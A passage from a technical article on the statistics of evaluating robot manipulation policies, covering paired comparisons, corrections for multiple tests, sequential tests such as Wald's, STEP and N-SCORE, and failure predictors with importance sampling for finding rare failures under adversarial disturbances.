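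Kress-Gazit and colleagues also show that two policies can fail in different ways even when their success rates are too close to separate. In a task that involved putting an energy bar on a tray, policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts and policy B in 14. Six of A's seven failures came from missing or dropping the bar. B picked up the bar every time, and all six of its failures came from leaving it in the wrong place or moving away from the tray.

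One policy kept hold of the bar in 14 of 20 trials and the other in all 20. If the tester had planned this comparison in advance, the p-value would have been about 0.02. Because the tester noticed the pattern only afterwards, it is a good reason to run a new test but not proof of a difference. A difference could matter a great deal in an adversarial test, because a policy with a weak grip may fail more often when somebody pulls the object.

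### What pairing saves

Some starting scenes are hard for any policy. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding test, a second policy mostly failed from one of the arrangements where the first did too. If each policy starts from a different random set of scenes, one may get more of the hard ones by chance. Running both from the same scenes removes this source of noise.

In a paired test, only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails show which is better. Let *d* be the share of such pairs and *Δ* the difference between the success rates. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired successes and failures, needs about

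*N* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *Δ*²))² / *Δ*²

pairs for 80% power. The table shows how the number falls as the policies' results become more alike.

| Share of pairs with different outcomes | Pairs to tell 60% from 80% | Pairs to tell 60% from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated outcomes (44% and 46%) | 84 | 359 |
| 40% | 77 | 312 |
| 30% | 57 | 234 |
| 20% | 37 | 155 |

If the two policies' results are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number of rollouts needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* assumes that one policy succeeds and the other fails in 30% of pairs. In that case, telling a 60% success rate from an 80% one takes 57 pairs, or 114 rollouts, about 30% fewer than the 164 needed without pairing. The survey acknowledges that published tests do not report how often paired results differ, so its figure is a guess. Across its proposed protocol, which also includes unpaired tests on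 unfamiliar objects, pairing would cut the total from 1,200 rollouts to 942.

Matched trials have to use the same workspace layout as well as the same objects. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, one policy's completion rate fell from 58% to 36% when the external camera and the destination bin were on opposite sides of the workspace. This 22-point drop was larger than the gap between that policy and the policy closest to it.

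Human disturbances are harder to match between trials. When a person slides the cup by hand, the speed, direction and timing will differ each time, and the policies also approach the cup differently. Two trials that start from the same picture can therefore present different problems a few seconds later.

This variation makes the outcomes within a pair differ more often, so pairing saves fewer trials. If it raised the share of pairs with different outcomes from 30% to 40%, the tester would need 77 pairs instead of 57 to tell 60% from 80%, almost as many as the 82 trials per policy in an unpaired test. An imperfect match does not bias the comparison as long as the errors don't favour one policy. The tester should therefore randomise which policy goes first in each pair, since the second slide may be better aimed than the first.

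Keeping the tester unaware of which policy is running may be difficult too. Arkhangelskiy blinded the robot's operator but not the video annotator, because policies can be recognisable from how smoothly they move or how they grasp. An adversarial tester watches those movements closely to time the disturbance, so may also recognise the policy. A machine that repeats the same push would help with both problems, but only for disturbances it can apply.

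### Measuring progress and time

Recording only success or failure discards information that could help distinguish two policies. For the five long physical tasks, Barreiros and colleagues also scored the share of milestones the robot reached, such as picking up the apple. The fine-tuned policy was clearly better on four tasks by this measure, but on only two by success rate. The statistical test for these milestone scores relies on an approximation, so its error rate is less certain.

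Arkhangelskiy instead measured how long each placement took. A robot arm moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another under four policies. For each policy and object, he plotted the share of placements completed against time. If the robot lost an item outside the bins, the placement counted as never completed. If time ran out during an attempt, he recorded only that the placement would have taken longer than the time observed.

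His test finds the largest vertical gap between the two policies' curves for each object and averages the four gaps. It then repeatedly shuffles together rollouts from both policies to see how large an average gap chance alone would produce. It shuffles whole rollouts, not individual placements, because placements in the same rollout tend to go well or badly together.

To measure power, Arkhangelskiy drew 300 smaller samples from the recorded rollouts at each sample size. With 25 rollouts per policy and object, the time test detected a difference between two policies, GR00T and ACT, in at least 80% of the samples. Comparisons of success rates at deadlines of 30 and 60 seconds did not reach 80% detection even with 30 rollouts. The time test needed 30 rollouts to reach 80% detection for OpenPI and ACT, and with 30 it detected a difference between OpenPI and GR00T in only 63% of the samples.

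A fixed deadline compares policies at only one point on their completion curves. At 30 seconds, GR00T had completed 51% of placements and ACT 44%, a gap of seven points. For the three closest pairs of policies, the widest gaps on individual objects averaged 12 to 18 points, but they occurred at different times. The new test can use those gaps without anyone choosing the right deadline in advance.

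Twenty-five rollouts per object meant 100 per policy across the four objects, with an average of four or five placements in each rollout. The 80% power estimate is probably optimistic, because the smaller samples came from one set of recordings and the calculation treats the differences in that set as the true ones. The test's false-positive rate was about 6%, slightly above the intended 5%.

Arkhangelskiy estimates that the time test needs about one-thirtieth as many rollouts as a paired test of success rates. He puts the paired test at 600 to 1,500 pairs per object to detect a five-point difference, but his formula gives about 310 to 780, which would roughly halve the claimed advantage. The estimate also assumes that the paired test is detecting a five-point gap in success while the time test is detecting the larger gaps between the curves, so it is a poor guide to how much another lab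 would save.

A difference between two curves also does not show which policy is better. ACT came first on a measure that rewards very fast placements but third on average time. The tester has to decide beforehand whether speed or eventual success matters more.

An adversarial test could measure the time from when the cup moves until the robot has it securely again. Suppose two policies both recover within a minute in 80% of trials, but one usually takes five seconds and the other 20. Comparing success rates would not distinguish them however many trials the tester ran, while comparing recovery times probably would after relatively few. A trial in which the robot drops the cup and can't retrieve it would count as never recovered, so the comparison would still include the failures of a fast but careless policy.

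### Correcting for many comparisons

If a tester compares two equally good policies under ten disturbances, with a 5% false-positive rate for each comparison, the chance of finding at least one false difference is about 40%.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of comparisons, as with the bounds for HiFun's six tasks. Three policies make three pairs, so Barreiros and colleagues tested each pair at about 1.7% to keep the total for each task at 5%. They did not correct for the number of tasks because they considered the resulting thresholds too strict. Over 16 simulated tasks, the chance of falsely finding a difference between the same two policies at least once could therefore reach about 24%.

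That many false results could not explain the fine-tuned policy's ten wins under changed conditions, but they could explain an isolated result. The single-task policy won one simulated task in ordinary conditions and one in changed conditions. The first win clearly reflects a real fault in the fine-tuned policy, since its robot never left the starting position in 89 of 200 rollouts. The team found no particular cause for the second, so chance is harder to rule out.

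Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of trials needed. With ten disturbances, each comparison has to use a 0.5% error rate, so distinguishing a 60% success rate from an 80% one takes 139 trials per policy for each disturbance instead of 82. For two policies, the total rises from 1,640 trials to 2,780, or from about 31 hours to 52 at 67 seconds per trial.

Holm's method gives the same protection with somewhat more power. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold. A tester who only needs to know which policy does better on average can instead plan a single comparison over an equal mix of disturbances. That takes about nine trials per policy for each disturbance, but it can't show which disturbances cause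 the difference.

When a tester tries several disturbances and picks the one that caused the most failures, its measured failure rate is likely to be too high. Suppose ten disturbances each cause failure 20% of the time and the tester tries each one 20 times. There is about a 60% chance that at least one will cause seven or more failures, an apparent rate of 35% or higher. The tester should run new trials of the worst-looking disturbance and calculate its failure rate from those alone. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* suggests 40 trials per type of change to rank the changes, and 101 trials with a change and 101 without it before claiming that the change lowers performance.

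## Stopping a test early with STEP and its successor

A sequential test allows a decision after any trial while keeping the error rate below its limit. The sample sizes in the previous section are valid only if the tester checks the results once, after a fixed number of trials. Suppose a tester plans 50 disturbed trials per policy, and after 15 each, policy B has recovered from almost every slide and policy A from almost none. Stopping there would save 70 trials, or about 40 minutes at 35 seconds each. Sequential testing saves a lot of time when two policies differ clearly, but very little when the aim is to show that failures are rare.

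### Checking an ordinary test after every trial

If a tester runs an ordinary significance test after every trial and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive grows with the number of trials. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives figures that the statisticians Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated in 1969 for a test with a nominal Type I error rate of 5%. With five equally spaced looks at the data, the real rate is 14.2%. It rises to 37.4% with 100 looks and to 53% with 1,000. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, it reaches 100% if testing can continue indefinitely.

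Those figures apply to measurements that follow a normal distribution. For successes and failures, the false positive rate grows more slowly, partly because the first few trials can't produce a significant result, whatever their outcomes. The Statistics in Seattle blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) recomputed the 1969 table for this case by simulation. It simulated experiments with a true success rate of 50% and tested after every trial whether the rate differed from 50%. About 10% of them had given a false positive by trial 20, 17% by trial 50 and 23% by trial 100.

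The same problem arises when a lab extends a test after a failure. A lab can rule out a 5% failure rate, with 95% confidence, by running 59 trials with no failures, 93 with at most one, or 124 with at most two. If it plans 59 trials, it might see a failure and extend the test to 93, then see a second failure and extend it to 124. A policy with a 5% failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing any one of these plans alone, but about a 9% chance of passing if the lab extends the test this way.

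One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each look. Ten looks at a 5% threshold raise the overall error rate to nearly 20%. McPherson showed in 1974 that a threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten looks brings the overall rate back to 5%, as the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts. McPherson also stressed that researchers should fix the number and timing of the looks beforehand.

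### Wald's test of a failure rate

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed a test that lets experimenters check the results after every observation. It was expected to reduce the number of observations needed so much that the US National Defense Research Committee wanted to keep it from the enemy. Wald submitted it as a restricted report in 1943 and could not publish it until 1945.

His sequential probability ratio test weighs two specific hypotheses against each other. Suppose a lab considers a failure rate of 1% under disturbance acceptable and a rate of 5% unacceptable. It allows a 5% chance of rejecting a policy with the acceptable rate, and a 5% chance of accepting one with the unacceptable rate. After each trial, the tester calculates how much more probable the results would be at a 5% failure rate than at 1%. With *k* failures and *s* successes so far, this ratio is

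*L* = (0.05 / 0.01)^*k* × (0.95 / 0.99)^*s*

*L* starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 5, and each success by about 0.96. The tester rejects the policy if *L* reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), accepts it if *L* falls to 1/19, and otherwise keeps testing.

*L* falls to 1/19 after 72 successes in a row. A failure raises the number of successes needed by about 39, which adds about 40 trials including the failure itself. The table shows when the test ends.

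| Failures so far | Reject if the latest failure came by trial | Accept at trial, if no more failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |
| 4 | 88 | 232 |

The plan of 59 trials without a failure gives the same protection against a policy with a 5% failure rate, but a policy with a 1% rate would pass only 55% of the time. To match Wald's test on both errors, a fixed plan needs 181 trials and must allow up to four failures. The next table compares the three, assuming that the tester stops a fixed plan as soon as the policy has failed too many times to pass.

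| Plan | Passes a 1% policy | Passes a 5% policy | Average trials for a 1% policy | Average trials for a 5% policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 trials, no failures | 55% | 5% | 45 | 19 |
| 181 trials, up to four failures | 96% | 5% | 180 | 99 |
| Wald's test | 97% | 5% | 112 | 79 |

For the acceptable policy, Wald's test saves 68 trials on average compared with the 181-trial plan, or about an hour and a quarter at RoboDojo's 67 seconds per trial.

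The test takes longest for a policy whose failure rate is between the two rates. A policy that fails 2.5% of the time needs about 160 trials on average, and nearly a third of such tests would still be undecided after 181. The test always ends eventually, but a lab can't book a robot for an unknown number of days. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* exaggerates the problem by claiming that the test would go on forever when the true rate is in between, and suggests that this is why medical researchers have rarely used it.

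The usual upper confidence bounds can be too low when a test stops early. After 72 trials without a failure, the ordinary formula gives an upper bound of 4.1% on the failure rate. The sequential test supports only the 5% bound it was designed for, because it would also have accepted some runs that contained failures.

### Little to save when nothing fails

Wald's test takes 72 trials to accept a policy that never fails, 13 more than the fixed plan, because the test reserves part of its error allowance for policies that pass after a failure.

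No other rule could accept it in fewer than 59 trials with the same protection, because a policy with a 5% failure rate has more than a 5% chance of completing any shorter run without a failure.

The number of trials needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate being tested. A fixed plan needs 2,995 trials without a failure to bound the failure rate below 0.1%. If a lab used Wald's test to distinguish an acceptable rate of 0.02% from an unacceptable 0.1%, with the same 5% error limits, a policy that never failed would need about 3,680 trials to pass. At 67 seconds each, those trials would take 68 hours.

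Sequential testing saves time on bad policies. If a policy fails in 20% of trials, the 1%-against-5% test would reject it after about 13 trials on average. Engineers who produce many versions of a policy can reject the weak ones after few trials and save the long runs for the rest. But every extra version they test is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck.

### How STEP decides when to stop

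Wald's test requires one specific success rate for each hypothesis. In a comparison of policies A and B, the hypothesis that they are equally good covers many rates, because both might succeed 20% of the time or 90% of the time. Snyder and colleagues developed STEP (Sequential Testing for Efficient Policy Comparison) to limit the error whatever the shared rate is.

Before the first trial, the tester chooses a limit on the Type I error, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials per policy. STEP then computes its full decision rule before testing starts, so the results can't influence the rule. The rule depends only on the number of trials each policy has had, A's successes and B's successes. For each combination of these three counts, it specifies whether to declare A better, declare B better or run one more trial of each policy.

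Each decision to stop could be wrong, because two equally good policies could have produced the same counts by chance. STEP spreads the allowed error evenly over the maximum number of trials. With a 5% limit and a maximum of 50 trials per policy, each trial adds 0.1 percentage points to the allowed error, so the chance of having wrongly declared B better by trial 10 can be at most 1%.

Suppose B succeeds and A fails in each of the first five pairs of trials. If the policies are equally good, the chance of this is at most 1 in 1,024, reached when both succeed half the time. Stopping on this result would use slightly less than the allowance for a single trial. After four such pairs, the maximum chance is 1 in 256, so stopping would use the allowance for about four trials.

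STEP makes this calculation for every possible pair of counts. For about 100 shared success rates between 0 and 1, it calculates how likely two equal policies are to reach each pair without having stopped earlier. It then marks as many pairs for stopping as it can while keeping the accumulated error within the allowance at every rate. This favours pairs that equal policies rarely reach, because they use little of the allowance. For pairs on the border between stopping and continuing, STEP can also stop with a probability between 0 and 1. As with Vincent and colleagues' bound, a lab should draw the random numbers for these decisions beforehand.

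If the trials run out before the counts reach a stopping combination, STEP ends without a decision, which doesn't mean the policies are equally good. A tester who sets the maximum at 500 trials can pause after 50 without a decision and resume later without invalidating the test, as long as the total stays below 500.

Spreading the error evenly is convenient, but Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that another schedule might do better. Allowing more error early would end easy comparisons sooner but leave less error for close ones.

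### The towel, spill and carrot tests

Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to four comparisons on physical robots with a 5% error limit. In most cases they ran a fixed number of trials first, then worked out when STEP would have stopped.

| Comparison | Success rates in the full test | Trials per policy or condition | STEP would have stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towel folding, after short and long training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
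| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Carrot on a plate, with distracting objects in 40% and 20% of scenes | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

The ranges for the first two tests come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 trials. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 delayed the decision by only four or five trials, so a tester can set the maximum high.

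In the towel test, stopping after 19 trials per policy would have saved 62 of the 100 rollouts. At 35 seconds per disturbed trial, that would save the tester about 36 minutes. Stopping early is more useful when a lab tests ten disturbances, because the easy comparisons finish early and leave more time for the close ones.

The spill result was partly luck. When Snyder and colleagues simulated the test 400 times with the same success rates, STEP needed 14 to 21 trials on average. An early stop also tends to exaggerate the difference between policies, because a test usually ends early when chance has widened the observed gap. A lab that needs to measure the gap, as well as identify the better policy, should keep running trials.

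Snyder and colleagues' spill test is the closest of the four to an adversarial comparison, because it measures one policy under two sets of conditions. A tester could use STEP in the same way to compare a policy's success rate with and without a sliding cup.

A tester should disturb every trial in one condition and none in the other. In the first carrot comparison, distracting objects appeared in 20% of scenes in one condition and 40% in the other, so the two conditions were alike most of the time. If the measured rates were exact, the policy would have succeeded in 77% of scenes without the objects and 32% of scenes with them, but this 45-point gap appeared in the comparison as only nine points. Comparing scenes that all had the objects with scenes that had none would probably have settled the question within a few dozen trials.

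The two success rates in the remaining carrot comparison were too close to tell apart with 100 trials. Snyder and colleagues calculated that even an ideal test, given both true success rates in advance, would need about 500 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting gaps this small. That is 1,000 rollouts for the two policies, or almost 19 hours at 67 seconds each.

In an earlier round of carrot tests, the team stopped after 150 of up to 200 planned trials per policy because they had already found a difference. They later discovered that a software error had kept the policies' rotation commands from reaching the robot correctly. The statistical result was still valid, but it compared two policies that couldn't work properly because of the error.

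### The basis of the 32% saving

Snyder and colleagues report that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential tests. This figure appears to come from a simulated cube-stacking task in which one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded in 3% of trials. At an error limit of 1%, STEP reached a decision after 225 trials per policy and the next best method after 329. When the team repeated the comparison with 400 randomly generated sets of results, STEP averaged 266 trials and the other method 328, or 19% fewer for STEP.

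On physical robots, STEP did not consistently need fewer trials than the older methods. With a maximum of 50 trials, it needed 19 for the towel task, while the others needed 17 and 20. All the methods needed seven or eight trials for the spill task.

The cube-stacking result is still relevant to rare failures because STEP treats success and failure symmetrically. Comparing a policy that never fails with one that fails 3% of the time would take as many trials as the cube-stacking comparison, which averaged about 530 rollouts for the two policies together. At 67 seconds each, that is about ten hours.

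### Evidence that grows like a gambler's money

STEP records only whether a trial succeeded and needs a maximum number of trials. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions with a method called N-SCORE, which they presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026.

N-SCORE works with any score between 0 and 1. The tester starts with evidence *E* = 1 and runs A and B once each. If they score *r*_A and *r*_B, the tester updates the evidence:

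new *E* = *E* × (1 + *b*(*r*_B − *r*_A))

This is like a gambler betting a share *b* of their money that B will score higher. N-SCORE sets *b*, a number between 0 and 1, before each pair of trials, using only earlier results. When *E* reaches 1 divided by the error limit (20 for a limit of 5%), the tester can stop and declare B better.

If B is no better than A, each bet is fair at best, so the gambler can't expect to make money. A gambler with more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times their starting money could make an average profit by stopping at that point, which is impossible in such a game. The chance is therefore at most 5%, however often the tester checks the results and however long the test runs. This result is called Ville's inequality. It means a tester can stop because the robot needs repair and resume a month later with the same policies and conditions, without having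 planned the break.

The paper's formal theorem misstates this guarantee as a limit on the probability that B is no better, given that the test has declared it better. The proof instead limits the probability of declaring B better when it isn't.

When success scores 1, failure scores 0 and the stake is fixed at 0.5, each pair that B wins multiplies the evidence by 1.5, each loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. To reach 20, B needs eight wins if it never loses and ten if it loses once.

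The stake affects how soon the test can end. A stake of 1 doubles the evidence after every win, but a single complete loss reduces it to zero, from which it can never recover. If B wins a share *w* of the pairs and loses a share *l*, the evidence grows fastest in the long run at a stake of

*b* = (*w* − *l*) / (*w* + *l*)

If A succeeds 60% of the time and B 90%, independently, B wins 36% of pairs and loses 6%. The best stake is then about 0.71, and the evidence typically reaches 20 after about 25 pairs. A tester doesn't know these percentages in advance, so N-SCORE estimates them from earlier trials, grouping similar scores together if the scale is continuous. A poor estimate slows the test but doesn't make it less reliable.

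### A worked example with graded scores

Suppose a tester slides the cup in six pairs of trials. The robot earns a quarter point each for touching the cup, gripping it, lifting it and putting it on the shelf. The table shows how the evidence changes with a stake of 0.5, first with these graded scores and then with only complete successes counted.

| Pair | A's score | B's score | Evidence, graded | Evidence, success or failure |
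|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.93 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.99 | 0.75 |

Both policies fail in the fourth pair, so a record of successes alone doesn't distinguish them there. The graded scores do, because B lifted the cup while A only touched it. If the same six results kept repeating, the graded evidence would pass 20 at pair 25.

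Each policy completes the task in two of the six trials, so their observed success rates are equal. B averages 0.79 points and A 0.5 because B usually gets further before failing. The graded test would correctly show that B makes more progress on average, but a buyer who needs the cup on the shelf would have no reason to prefer B.

### What graded scores saved on Toyota's robots

*Beyond Binary Success* applied N-SCORE to the milestone scores, which have six to eight possible values, from the long tasks in the Toyota evaluation. As with most of the STEP results, the savings are retrospective because the rollouts already existed.

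The table gives the total for both policies over five tasks. When a test reached no decision, the total includes all the available trials.

| Rollouts | Fixed-size test | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulated | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

N-SCORE's advertised savings of up to 70% over fixed-size tests and 50% over binary methods come from the simulated tasks, where it used 598 rollouts, compared with 2,000 for the fixed-size test and 1,280 for the binary method. On the physical robots, it saved 43% compared with the fixed-size test and 24% compared with STEP.

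The saving over a fixed-size test also depends on how large that test was. If Toyota's team had chosen 100 physical trials per policy instead of 50, every easy comparison would have shown a larger percentage saving, even though the method was the same.

Stopping early accounts for only part of the gain. On the physical robots, STEP saved 124 rollouts by stopping early with success-or-failure scores, and graded scores saved another 90. Graded scores also led to decisions on four of the five tasks instead of two, matching the counts in Toyota's analysis of the full data. The apple-slicing task took 29 trials per policy with graded scores, but STEP had not reached a decision after all 50.

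The choice of betting method mattered less. An older method by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, also using graded scores, needed 260 physical rollouts, fewer than N-SCORE's 286. With only success or failure recorded, N-SCORE needed 388, slightly more than STEP. Because a betting test must allow for stopping at any time, it usually leaves part of its error allowance unused. STEP is therefore the better choice for a test that records only success or failure and has a fixed maximum number of rollouts.

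N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on data from RoboArena, where evaluators score how much of a task each policy completes. It separated all four policies after 1,419 rollouts. The older betting method used 1,881 rollouts and left two policies unresolved. STEP, which considered only whether each rollout succeeded, used 1,979 and also left two unresolved.

Snyder and colleagues say that graded scoring takes essentially no more effort than recording success. This is plausible when a tester is already watching the robot, but less so when a lab relies on a classifier to check the final image, because a picture of a cup on the table doesn't show whether the robot ever lifted it.

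### Matched pairs and testers who adapt

These tests rely on independent trials. RoboArena's evaluators run every policy from the same starting scene before changing it, so the policies' results can be correlated. *Beyond Binary Success* warns in an appendix that this could make a test overconfident if scenes that suit one policy tend to make the other fail.

The warning is justified for STEP, whose calculation treats A's and B's results as independent, but it seems too cautious for N-SCORE. The expected change in N-SCORE's evidence depends only on the difference between the two average scores, and matching the scenes doesn't alter those averages, so the error limit still holds as long as one pair doesn't influence the next. N-SCORE therefore suits a tester who wants to use the same starting scene and planned slide for both policies.

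A tester that adapts is a bigger problem. Manufacturers face a milder version when they inspect their products. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an industrial standard, assumes that defects occur randomly and independently, and its plans are meant mainly for samples from a process. An adversarial tester departs further from that assumption than a manufacturing process does, because it deliberately looks for the robot's weak spots.

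Suppose a policy fails in 1% of trials under a planned mix of slides, but in 20% when the cup moves to the left. After 30 successes, the tester notices the weakness and slides the cup left every time. The 1%-against-5% test would then reject the policy after about 16 more trials on average. Rejection would be correct for slides to the left, but the policy would still fail in only 1% of trials under the planned mix. A tester who gets tired and slides the cup more gently could instead pass a policy that should fail.

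N-SCORE can still be used when the tester adapts, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose the tester chooses each disturbance in light of earlier results, then applies it to both policies in random order without knowing which is which. If B were no better than A against any of these disturbances, every bet would still be fair or unfavourable, and the evidence would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 therefore supports the claim that B does better against at least some of the disturbances used, but not that B is better on average over a mix fixed beforehand. The paper doesn't discuss this case, but the conclusion follows from the same argument as its main guarantee. The same reasoning doesn't work for STEP, which assumes that each policy has one success rate throughout.

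Neither method corrects for a tester who pushes the robot more gently when one policy is running. More trials will make any wrong conclusion this causes look more certain.

### Rare catastrophes and near misses

Graded scores help with rare dangerous failures only if near misses also change the score. Suppose policy A closes its gripper on the tester's hand once in 500 trials and policy B never does. If the test records only whether this happens, the two policies tie in almost every pair. Even at the highest stake, one pair can at most double the evidence, so reaching 20 takes at least five pairs in which A fails and B doesn't. At one failure in 500 trials, this would take 2,500 pairs on average, or 93 hours at 67 seconds per trial. The tester would have to use a dummy hand, because the gripper would close on it at least five times.

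Now suppose the tester scores each trial from 0 to 1 by how far the gripper stayed from the hand. If A averages 0.6 and B 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the evidence would typically reach 20 after about 50 pairs. Every trial contributes to this result, including those in which nothing went wrong.

The faster test shows only that B keeps a greater distance on average. This is useful if accidents happen when an ordinary approach comes a little too close, but not if A's accidents come from a different fault, such as a camera freezing while the gripper closes, because trials without that fault would look normal.

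An average score can favour the more dangerous policy. Suppose policy A always earns 0.9 points for its progress and never hurts anyone, while policy B earns 0.95 in 99% of trials but injures the tester and earns zero in the other 1%. B's average is about 0.94, so with enough trials N-SCORE would rank B higher. The tester should count injuries separately and require an upper bound on their rate, which takes the same long run of trials without injury as before.

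## Searching for rare failures with a failure predictor

At RoboDojo's 67 seconds per trial, a failure that happens once in 500 random trials takes about nine hours of testing to appear. A tester who knew which disturbances were most likely to cause it could find it much sooner. A failure predictor is a learned model that estimates, before a trial starts, how likely a policy is to fail from a given starting condition. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed, entirely in simulation, how to train one for a policy that hardly ever fails by learning from weaker versions of the same policy. Later researchers tested related ideas on physical robots in a few hundred trials.

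### Learning from weaker versions of a policy

One of Uesato and colleagues' policies learned by trial and error to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After about 300,000 training attempts, it fell only about once in 110,000. At that rate, another 300,000 attempts would produce two or three falls, far too few to learn what they have in common.

The same policy had fallen much more often earlier in its training. Uesato and colleagues assumed that it had fallen for related reasons, so they trained the predictor on the existing records. Each record contained the starting condition, the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the policy's movements and the outcome. They left out the very beginning of training, when the policy failed all the time.

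To find a failure, the software draws 10,000 starting poses at random and uses the predictor to rate the risk of each one, which takes almost no compute. It runs the policy only from the pose with the highest predicted risk. If the body doesn't fall, the software repeats the process with another 10,000 poses.

The predictor doesn't have to get the overall failure rate right. If it overestimates every risk tenfold, it still ranks the most dangerous pose first. Failures of a much weaker policy can therefore be useful, provided the same conditions are difficult for both policies.

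The other test used a driving simulator. The starting condition was the shape of the track, and a failure was any collision with a wall. The table shows the median results for finding one failure across five policies in each domain. It also shows the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure, random testing | 1,000 episodes | 110,000 episodes |
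| Finding one failure, with the predictor | 5 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Reduction | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Estimating the rate, random testing | 11,000 episodes | 510,000 episodes |
| Estimating the rate, with the predictor | 750 episodes | 15,000 episodes |
| Reduction | 14-fold | 34-fold |

The large reductions in trials apply to finding a single failure. Estimating the failure rate takes more trials because the test has to cover every condition in which the policy might fail, and a failure on one track doesn't help predict failures on the others. On a physical robot, five trials would take less than six minutes and 750 would take 14 hours.

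A failure predictor can save fewer trials when the policy is less reliable. If the policy fails in 5% of random trials, a tester needs 20 trials on average to see a failure, so even a perfect predictor couldn't reduce that number more than 20-fold.

The comparison also leaves out the work of collecting the predictor's training data, because the records were left over from training the policy. The driving predictor learned from 150,000 episodes, which would take a physical robot 116 days of continuous running at 67 seconds each. A policy that learns from recordings of people doesn't attempt the task during training, so it produces no failures for a predictor to learn from. A lab would have to run earlier versions of the policy to collect them.

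### When the final policy fails in new ways

Suppose early versions of a policy dropped the cup whenever a tester slid it to the left. Further training fixed this, but the final version loses track of a cup that tips over. A tester using a predictor trained on the early failures would keep sliding the cup to the left. The robot would recover every time, and the tester might conclude that it was safe. Random testing would occasionally tip the cup and expose the remaining failure.

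Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. They also found that a simpler alternative to the predictor, rerunning the exact starting conditions that had caused failures in training, can miss the final policy's failures. For one of the five humanoid policies, none of these conditions caused a fall, although the policy could still fall from others. In the driving test, fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that the final test allowed, and the final policies succeeded in all of those cases. The predictor did better because it had learned what difficult conditions had in common.

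Failures also differ between separately trained policies. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed hazardous objects in a simulated robot's path to provoke unsafe behaviour. A fixed position often didn't work reliably across policies, so they moved the object after each attempt, towards the point where the gripper had come closest or had closed. Within ten adjustments, the unsafe behaviour appeared in up to 95.5% of episodes, depending on the policy. A list of disturbances that made an earlier policy fail is therefore a reasonable starting point for testing a new one, but the tester should expect to adapt it.

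Predictors can also become unreliable when the scene changes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied predictors that watch a policy's internal signals during a rollout and warn of a coming failure. On a real robot in unfamiliar conditions, a predictor prepared only on ordinary rollouts had an F1 score of 0.41 for the π0 policy. Missed failures and false alarms both lower F1, and a perfect score is 1. Calling every rollout a failure would have scored 0.73. Preparing the predictor on varied scenes and instructions raised its score only to 0.54. These predictors raise alarms rather than choose tests, but a tester who relied on one to pick disturbances would face the same problem.

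A simple safeguard is to choose half the trials with the predictor and half at random. In the worst case, the predictor is useless and the test takes twice as long as purely random testing.

### Weighting the results back to ordinary use

Directed trials overrepresent difficult conditions, so their raw failure rate is too high. If the tester knows how much each condition is overrepresented, a weighted average can correct for it.

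Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of condition *x* in use, *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the policy fails under it. The failure rate in use is the sum of *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all conditions. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) changes nothing:

failure rate in use = Σ *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

The right-hand side is the average, over conditions drawn as in the test, of the failure probability multiplied by a weight *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The tester can therefore estimate the rate from *n* trials as

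estimate = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ) / *n*

where *c* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. This is called importance sampling. On average it gives the right answer for any choice of *q*, as long as the test includes every condition that occurs in use and can cause a failure. A bad predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

Suppose that somebody pulls the cup away at the last moment in 2% of grasps in ordinary use. The tester runs 100 trials, 50 with this disturbance and 50 drawn from the rest of ordinary use. The robot fails in ten of the trials with the disturbance and one of the others, a raw failure rate of 11%.

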